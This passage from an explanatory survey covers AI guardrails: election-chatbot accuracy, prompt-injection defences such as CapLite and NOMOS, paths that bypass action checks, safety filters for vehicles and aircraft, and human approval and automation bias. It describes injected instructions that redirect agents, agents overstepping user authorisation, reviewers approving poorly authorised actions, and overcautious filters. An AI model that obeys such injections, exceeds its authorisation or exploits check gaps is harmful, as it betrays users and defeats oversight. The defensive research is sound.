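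de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June 2026 on questions about voting in ten states. The models could search the web, and the researchers compared their answers with official sources. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark even gave the wrong date for election day. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the error rates may be lower elsewhere.

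The models did much better when a question contained a false claim about elections. They usually refuted the claim, and none endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time. A guardrail aimed only at false claims would therefore miss most of the harmful answers, which were responses to honest questions about dates and documents.

How researchers access a model can affect such results. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six models through developer interfaces (APIs), which may lack the filters and election safeguards that companies add to their own chatbots. Meta raised this objection to an earlier test, described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, and its spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use that model to ask about elections. Proof News acknowledged the limitation but replied that many apps use these interfaces, so voters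 may get answers from the models without knowing it. Safeguards that exist only in a company's own chatbot do not protect these voters. Consumer chatbots can also be inaccurate. In the June test, the researchers questioned Muse Spark through Meta's ordinary chatbot, and only 61% of its English answers were accurate and complete. This was the lowest share of the six models, but the different method makes a direct comparison unreliable.

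A service could answer voting questions using only current official pages and send voters to their state's election website when those pages don't contain the answer. Few chatbots seem to do this consistently. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that AI platforms directed voters to state election websites less than half the time.

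All these guardrails depend on a record that people accept as correct and keep up to date. Court decisions, drug lists, scientific papers and election rules come fairly close to this. There is no such record for whether a settlement offer is fair or what an unusual combination of symptoms means. A grammar can still keep the answer in the right format, and a program can confirm that the cited sources exist, but neither can establish that the conclusion is right. A conformal cut-off can't either, because setting it requires questions whose correct answers are already known.

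## Checking the actions of software agents and machines before they run

Actions are often easier to check than text. No program can establish that an unusual diagnosis is right, but a very simple one can detect that an agent is about to send money to an account its user never mentioned. A tool call has a name, such as "send payment", and a few arguments, such as a recipient and an amount, and other software can stop it before it takes effect. People can phrase dangerous instructions in many ways, but a payment to the wrong account always has the wrong account number in the same field.

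### Least privilege and isolation

Most agents read material that strangers can write, such as emails and web pages. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material to make the agent serve someone other than its user. A language model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same stream of tokens, and it sometimes follows the attacker's instructions.

Least privilege means giving a program only the powers its current task requires. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent asked to summarise an email. The agent doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting messages, and an instruction hidden in the email can't make it use tools it doesn't have. Their system reveals a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted step, such as the user confirming a recipient, has authorised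 it. The protection broke down in tests where injected text could forge that authorisation. The system also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a properly authorised tool.

Isolation limits what the agent's software can reach. The operator runs the software in a closed environment that has no direct network connection and can access only certain files, so a program the agent writes can't send data to an outside server, even if it was written to do so.

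Both measures require few resources and work well for narrow tasks. An assistant that answers email is harder to protect, because it has to read strangers' messages and send its own. The operator of such an agent also needs a check on each action.

### An email request in CapLite

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, describe a system that makes such checks without relying on a model to recognise an attack. Suppose a user writes, "Summarise the minutes of Tuesday's meeting and email the summary to anna@example.com." An attacker has added a line to the minutes telling the agent to send the customer list to a different address. CapLite handles the request in five steps:

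1. A planner reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It plans one email to anna@example.com and leaves the subject and text blank. From then on, no part of the system can add another write action, which is an action that changes something, such as sending, paying or deleting.
2. A reader finds and opens the minutes. It may be fooled by the attacker's line, but it can only look things up.
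3. Two components fill in the blanks. The binder fills in values such as dates by choosing from those the reader found, and it can't invent its own. The composer writes the subject and the summary.
4. The mediator, which is ordinary code, checks the finished email. The recipient must exactly match a value in the user's request.
5. The email goes out, and a reporter writes the reply to the user.

The email to the attacker's address never becomes a candidate action because it wasn't in the plan. If the attacker instead tried to change the recipient of the planned email, the mediator would block the email.

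The mediator applies the exact-match rule to every argument that determines whom or what an action affects, including amounts, accounts and file identifiers, so a request that mentions 100 dollars doesn't authorise a payment of 1 dollar. The mediator also checks web addresses before the reader opens them, since an agent can leak data by putting it in an address. CapLite uses the verbs in tools' names and descriptions to work out which tools write and which only read, and it blocks any tool it can't classify.

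This strictness is inconvenient. If the user had written "email it to Anna", her address would appear only in the contact list, and CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm it. Xu and colleagues considered a looser version that accepts a stored record whenever its name matches the user's words, but an attacker can plant a record with the same name. Such attacks succeeded in 23 of 103 attempts against the looser version and in none of 104 against the strict one.

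*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, an earlier system that also separates the plan from the untrusted data. One model writes a small program from the user's request, and a separate model handles the untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies rules about where it may go. Unlike CapLite's fixed plan, a program can repeat steps and choose between them, but a model has to write it correctly.

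### What the protection costs

Xu and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They compared CapLite with CaMeL and Progent, in the latter of which the model writes a list of permissions for each task.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
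|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

The researchers also audited the logs of 25,452 CapLite episodes, recomputing which actions each request permitted, and found no violations. This result is more convincing than a clean score from a classifier because it follows from the design: even a model that accepts every injected instruction can't add a write action. Both main rules are needed, however. In a smaller test on eight models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without the mediator, and 53 succeeded when the planner could add actions after reading the data.

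Methods that depend on the model's judgement did less well on the same eight models. Marking untrusted text so that the model could recognise it hardly changed the number of successful attacks. A detector for injected instructions cut the attack success rate from 16.9% to 3.0%, but the agents then completed only about as many ordinary tasks as they did with CapLite.

CapLite completes fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. In 43% of its failures, the planned write actions were wrong or missing. In another 38%, nothing was blocked, but the agent still got the task wrong. Requests for confirmation, which counted as failures in the test, were the main cause of only 8%.

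Better models may not close this gap. The largest model tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks unprotected and 42.3% with CapLite, a wider gap than the average. The performance loss with CaMeL also varies a lot between models. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report in *NOMOS* that losses ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations in CaMeL's original evaluation. In the test by Xu and colleagues, one small model failed to produce a working CaMeL program in 68% of episodes.

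The blocking rule determines whether the loss is acceptable. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an injection and the rates in the table hold. Over 1,000 tasks, an unprotected agent carries out about 0.17 attacks on average, and CapLite completes about 313 fewer tasks than that agent. CapLite is then worth using only if a successful attack is worse than about 1,900 uncompleted tasks. That is plausible for an agent that controls a company's bank account, but not for one that sorts a private calendar.

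### Turning a written policy into checks

CapLite takes its permissions from the user's request, but a company also has rules that its customers can't waive. For example, an airline might forbid changes to its cheapest tickets. A long policy with exceptions is hard for a guard model to apply, as the earlier bank example showed. If a rule concerns actions, a developer can use a model once to translate it into code, which then checks every tool call.

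Yu and colleagues built a system called NOMOS and found that the model often made mistakes when translating policies into rules. An online shop's policy required its agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. Another rule, about confirming changes, would have made the agent ask permission just to check a flight's status.

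NOMOS looks for such defects before it uses a rule. For instance, it checks whether a rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it or depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have. These checks compare lists of names and need no model. Based on them, NOMOS repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for the shop. After merging duplicates, it kept ten airline rules and five shop rules.

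A rule can pass these checks and still do the opposite of what the company intended. A telecoms policy required the agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. To find such errors, Yu and colleagues tested the rules on recordings of an unprotected agent's successful conversations. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

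The finished rules rely only on what the user writes and what the tools return. An agent's statement that "the user has approved this transfer" doesn't count as approval, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the agent to say this.

| Actions that changed a record | Broke the policy, unprotected | Broke the policy, with NOMOS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
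| Online shop | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

With NOMOS, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed its tasks more consistently over repeated attempts, so many of the earlier changes were evidently unnecessary. Violations for the airline fell 26-fold under a strict reading of the policy's confirmation rule and 14-fold under a more lenient one.

NOMOS also made the agent less useful in AgentDojo. It blocked every payment to an attacker's account in 288 banking attacks, but the agent completed only 70.8% of ordinary banking tasks, down from 79.2%. In the messaging tasks, repairing one weak rule reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. The repaired rule blocked actions that used names or addresses the user hadn't given. Agents are useful largely because they can look up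 such details themselves, but attackers can exploit this ability.

### Actions that bypass the check

A check on tool calls misses actions that an agent takes in other ways. An agent that can run code might save a file with the approved tool, write to the disk directly, or start a background program that writes the file an hour later. A company that checks only the approved tool would have no record of the other two methods.

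In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 such paths from an agent's decision to its effect, along with eight arrangements of controls. Their software of the same name compares a control's own records with those of the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files and networks. It classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. An action is prevented if something other than the policy check, such as a blocked network connection, makes it impossible.

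| Place of the check | Paths always checked, out of 15 |
|---|---:|
| Gateway between the agent and its web-based tools | 1 |
| Gateway for all its tools | 3 |
| Inside the agent's own software | 5 |
| Operating system kernel | 13 |

These figures come from an analysis of the designs, and some other paths are checked only in certain set-ups. Gateways are the largest group among the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified, although they cover the fewest paths. They are popular because they receive the full tool call and can apply a rule about payments or recipients. A check in the kernel can detect that a program opened a file but not which request led to it.

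The researchers then ran 15 test actions across four of the paths. A gateway combined with a check inside the agent's software covered all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading passwords. A kernel product called ActPlane also covered seven actions, far fewer than its position in the kernel would allow, because it monitors only certain kinds of events. It missed all the tool calls and one network message. By these results, a company that used both would have missed only the network message.

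Toyoda and colleagues measured coverage but not the quality of decisions, so a gateway that approved every action would still count as checking the actions that pass through it.

### Permitted actions with harmful content

The email to Anna passes all of CapLite's checks even if its text is false. The composer writes the summary from the minutes, and the attacker may have added a line to them saying that a supplier has a new bank account. Anna then receives a genuine email from a colleague with fraudulent payment details. Xu and colleagues state that CapLite doesn't constrain free text. They also excluded one of AgentDojo's attacks from the success rate because its only aim was to insert a sentence into the agent's final answer. In a recorded example, CapLite's answer included that sentence.

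NOMOS has the same limit because its rules cover tool calls, not what an agent writes. The rules can also allow a wrong payment, even though the arguments of a payment call describe the payment almost completely. In 8 of the 288 banking attacks, the agent redirected the attacker's payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the bank's policy allowed.

Checks on actions therefore work better for payments, bookings and deletions than for emails, reports or computer code, where most of the possible harm is in the content. A service can check that content with a classifier or guard model, with the error rates described earlier, or have a person approve it before it goes out.

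### A safety margin for a moving machine

Software controls a robot or vehicle by sending commands to its motors, brakes or steering, often many times a second. A person can't approve each command, but the physical effects are much easier to predict than the effects of an email. A safety filter predicts what the next command from a learned controller, such as a neural network trained by trial and error, would do, and overrides the command if it would be dangerous.

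Engineers first define a safety margin, h, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. For a car approaching an obstacle, h can be the distance that would be left between them if the car began an emergency stop now. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), can brake at 5 m/s², and takes 0.5 seconds to react. It covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 m before the brakes respond and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so it needs 15 m to stop, and h is the distance to the obstacle minus 15 m.

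A filter that waited until h reached zero would always brake as hard as possible. A gentler filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The closer the machine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it. If the margin shrinks as fast as the rule allows, h after t seconds is its starting value times e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 10 m is still at least about 3.7 m after one second and 1.4 m after two. A function h for which the machine can always satisfy this condition is called a control barrier function.

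With no braking, the car's margin shrinks by 10 m every second. With full braking it doesn't shrink at all, because the car is already making the stop that h allows for. Braking at half strength halves the rate to 5 m per second. The least braking that satisfies the condition at 10 m/s, with α = 1 per second, is then:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Fastest permitted loss of margin | Least braking required |
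|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 m | 25 m | 25 m/s | None |
| 25 m | 10 m | 10 m/s | None |
| 20 m | 5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 17 m | 2 m | 2 m/s | 4 m/s² |
| 15 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 5 m/s² |

If the learned controller brakes hard enough, the filter does not change its command. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that meets the condition. A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. The margin must also account for speed, because at 20 m/s the same car needs 10 + 40 = 50 m to stop.

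An overcautious filter can keep a machine from doing its job. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), researchers ran 1,000 simulated car races with each of several filters. One that only avoided danger kept 98.2% of races safe, but its car often stayed stuck behind a slower opponent and averaged 1.0 overtakes per race. Another, designed to reach and hold a goal as well as avoid danger, kept 98.0% of races safe and averaged 9.6 overtakes. Much of the first filter's caution did not make the car safer, just as a chatbot that refuses too much is often no safer for it.

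### Handing control to a trusted manoeuvre

The car's margin is easy to calculate because an emergency stop is a simple manoeuvre. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its filter needs another way to tell whether the aircraft can still avoid danger. One solution is to choose a simple, well-understood backup manoeuvre, which the filter repeatedly simulates from the aircraft's current position. If the simulated path stays within all the limits and ends in a safe state, the aircraft can still reach safety. The filter uses the smallest margin along the path as h.

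The simplest design gives the main controller full control while h is positive and switches to the backup when it reaches zero. Some fighter jets already have a system like this, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash into the ground. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two instead:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

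β sets how quickly the backup takes over as the margin h shrinks. At h = 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If β is 1, the pilot and the backup have equal weight at a margin of about 0.7, and the pilot has 95% of the control at a margin of 3.

The team tested this on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup manoeuvre. Over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The aircraft passed all 14 tests. It stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace even when the pilot steered straight at them, but it sometimes exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by a fraction of a g.

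Those small violations happened because the filter's model of the aircraft was too simple. It treated the jet as a single point, ignored wind, and simplified how the jet responds to commands. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, so the safety margin must cover any difference between the model and the machine. If a wet road halved the car's braking to 2.5 m/s², the car would need 25 m to stop, and a filter that still assumed 15 m would act far too late.

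Blending also made the aircraft bounce gently up and down as control shifted back and forth when the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some. The tests show that the filter can restrain a determined pilot in a real jet, but a human flew all of them, so they don't show how it would work with a learned controller, which might react differently when the filter overrides its commands.

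### When the sensors are wrong

A filter calculates its margin from sensor readings. Suppose the car's sensor reports 18 m to the obstacle when the true distance is 13 m. The filter calculates a margin of 3 m and requires only moderate braking. But even with full braking, the car would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) studied this problem with simulated delivery drones. A learned controller kept the drones at least 100 m apart by raising, lowering or holding their speed. The researchers then distorted the drones' satellite position readings by up to 60 m in the way that best concealed danger.

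They compared two defences that used the same worst-case estimate, in which the drones were closer together than they appeared. The first, a conventional safety filter, checked the controller's commands against that estimate and made almost no difference. The second gave the worst-case positions to the controller and left its commands alone. It reduced near-collisions, in which drones came within 100 m of each other, by about 90%, from 0.24 to 0.02 per run.

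Zongo and Wei explain that the filter looked only one second ahead and disrupted the controller's plans, which resolved conflicts over many steps. Their filter was fairly crude, with a hand-written margin and only three possible commands, so the result doesn't rule out better filters. When satellite signals were perfect, correcting the positions raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run because the drones were avoiding dangers that didn't exist. This defence also depends entirely on the controller reacting well, while a filter on commands can provide its own guarantee if its model and readings are right.

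### When stopping isn't safe

Every safety filter needs a state that the machine can reach and remain in without danger. For a robot arm, this may mean stopping, but a drone can't switch off its motors in mid-air, and a car stopped in the wrong place can be a hazard.

A cautious fallback can fail when many machines use it at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote team for confirmation before crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street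 with their hazard lights flashing.

Requesting help from a remote human is sensible when one car is uncertain, but it works badly when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, so a fallback that needs a remote human can fail in the same emergency that triggers it. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. In terms of the blocking rule, Waymo had underestimated the harm of a needless stop, which rises sharply when the stopped cars may be in the way of ambulances.

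In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved its first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human, have their safety management audited, and monitor how the vehicles perform on the road. Countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement have six months to object to the draft, a period that runs into 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

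Much of this is auditing and reporting, which can improve a fallback only after it has gone wrong somewhere and someone has reported the problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal in which the engineering association SAE pointed out a gap in the draft. Manufacturers had to report a vehicle that failed to reach its fallback state when it needed to, but not one that reached it and stopped somewhere unsafe. For example, a car that came to a controlled stop across the exit of a fire station would not have counted as a failure.

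## Human approval before an output takes effect

When a clinic's AI agent wants to change the settings on a child's insulin pump, the clinic can hold the change until a nurse approves it. To prevent harm, the nurse needs time to look at the case, information such as the child's weight and last dose, the skill to recognise a wrong setting, and the power to refuse. If any of these is missing, the approval delays the change but adds little safety. The nurse may formally have the power to refuse but not in practice, for instance if a manager treats every refusal as a delay the nurse must explain.

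### Approving every output or only some

Utah is trying several kinds of review in turn. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Healthesystems, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy, and doctors review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. Fortune (2026) instead describes the first phase as 250 renewals for each category of drug, and reports that doctors will later check only 10% of renewals.

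Only the review in the first phase can stop a wrong renewal, because the later reviews are audits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample is small and the doctors work with Doctronic, but if the 9% disagreement rate persisted, renewals that doctors would have disagreed with would start reaching patients once advance approval ended.

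A service can also select some outputs for human approval before they take effect. Reviewing a random 10% of outputs is useful for estimating the error rate, but it can stop only about 10% of the errors. Selecting the riskiest outputs works better if the service can recognise them. If a classifier flags 90% of the dangerous outputs and a reviewer stops 80% of those, together they stop 72% of all dangerous outputs.

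### Approval fatigue in a coding agent

The best measurements of how people handle frequent approval requests come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because if 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

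To find out whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in "auto mode", which approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

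The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring their approval as well would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted them all day.

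Testers also became less attentive over a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, where people who have approved many similar requests stop reading them. Some users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

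Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan is a single decision, written in ordinary language, about something the user cares about. These percentages don't measure how well people detect danger, since a user may reject a safe plan for being too complicated.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose database is at stake. The experiment also doesn't show how many harmless commands each side would have blocked. Anthropic's data from real use also favored auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared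 with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Independent surveys make approval fatigue plausible. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that a third of practitioners said they became less careful about permission requests over time, though 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents did this more often than those who didn't, so warnings alone are unlikely to be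 enough.

### Why the classifier's miss rate varies from 11% to 81%

The classifier's 89% also doesn't reliably predict how it performs elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a miss rate of 17% on real cases, and an outside test found a miss rate of 81%.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including commands, go to a classifier. The classifier is a cascade, with a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a second stage that reasons before it decides. Both see the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

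The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The 17% comes from 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the code's history.

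Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the outside test harder. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, they wrote 128 requests for routine system administration in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets or the risk were not. These requests led to 253 actions that changed something.

| Test of auto mode | What the classifier had to recognise | Missed |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
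| Anthropic, earlier version | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Actions beyond an ambiguous request | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier saw | The same | 70.3% |

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from actions that never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, and an agent can sometimes delete a record by editing the file that lists it. Without these edits, the miss rate was still 70.3%, and the classifier also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't see the two results as contradictory.

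Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same 128 tasks on newer products in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Claude Code's check missed 54% of the forbidden actions, Qwen Code's missed 80% and OpenAI Codex's missed 93%. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, so the check is marked wrong if it lets the agent delete a colleague's.

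When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's misses on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrong blocks from 42% to 2%. The other two products also improved greatly. Using a stronger model as the checker did not produce a similar improvement. The added rules came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be.

Some errors remained because the reviewer approved actions even after recognising a problem with them. In one run with the rules stated, Codex approved 16 actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, nearly always because the damage seemed small or reversible.

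For these tasks, the user knows whose files they meant, which is information the classifier lacks. It makes sense for the agent to ask about the limits of the task once, at the start, instead of asking for approval fifty times afterwards. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rules stated, none of the three agents even proposed a forbidden action.

### Showing the effects of a command

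A user who reads every request can still approve something destructive, because most requests show only the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so an identical request can remove easily rebuilt files in one folder and the source code and its whole history in another.

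A system called Caper first runs a command in an isolated copy of the project and records what the command changes, reads and tries to send. It then gives a short report of these effects to a model, which approves the command or has it undone. In tests where the harm was hidden inside a harmless-looking tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. Nobody has tested whether people do as well as the model with such reports, but "this will delete 214 source files" is easier to judge than the name of a script. Effects outside the computer, such as a sent email, can't be undone, so Caper cuts off the network while it tests a command.

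People did considerably better than Anthropic's testers when the requests were readable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages. Participants who reviewed a plain-language description of each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. They had few requests to judge, and more than a third were excessive, so they had less reason to approve requests without reading them.

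Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They got about 11 approval requests instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Most had set their rules to "ask", and they usually said yes when asked. Reducing the number of requests evidently doesn't by itself make people more careful, at least when they would otherwise get only 18.

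### Doctors who check AI advice

Wrong advice affects even doctors' judgement, although they have far more expertise than the average person approving an AI assistant's actions. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, but for half the doctors, that advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

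Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% for doctors who received correct advice and 73.3% for those whose advice was wrong in three cases. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the doctors with faulty advice scored about 23 percentage points lower on them. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

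Signing off on a finished draft is closer to approval in the strict sense. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, 4 of which contained errors. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Careful checking also takes up time the drafts are meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which errors and unnecessary details gave doctors more editing to do.

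Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

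Changing what doctors see, and when, may help more than general training. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A hospital could ask for the doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave some of its 72 doctors ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those given no extra information, but the interval around that estimate runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The benefit also depends on the other models not sharing ChatGPT's error.

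Human review works well when the reviewer has something to compare the draft with. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer with the recording or a good memory of the appointment can check a note against what the patient said, but has no such record for a diagnosis that nobody has confirmed yet. Even in notes, reviewers find omissions harder to spot than incorrect statements.

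### The lawyer's signature

Lawyers usually have better evidence to check than doctors do, and the law makes them responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. Neither using AI nor delegating the research to a colleague changes this duty. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one lawyer used ChatGPT for the research, and a colleague signed the filing with the invented decisions without reading the cases.

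The High Court in England took a similar position in June 2025. It held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, and it warned that serious failures could lead to proceedings for contempt of court.

Court filings are unusually well suited to human approval. A lawyer signs a limited number of filings, can look up every cited case and faces personal penalties for failing to do so. Yet courts keep finding invented citations, because a lawyer can accept responsibility by signing without checking the cases. A firm could require the signer to attach a copy of each cited decision, taken from a court database, with the relevant passage marked, which would be hard to do without opening the cases. People who represent themselves have to sign under the same rule, usually without legal training.

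### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

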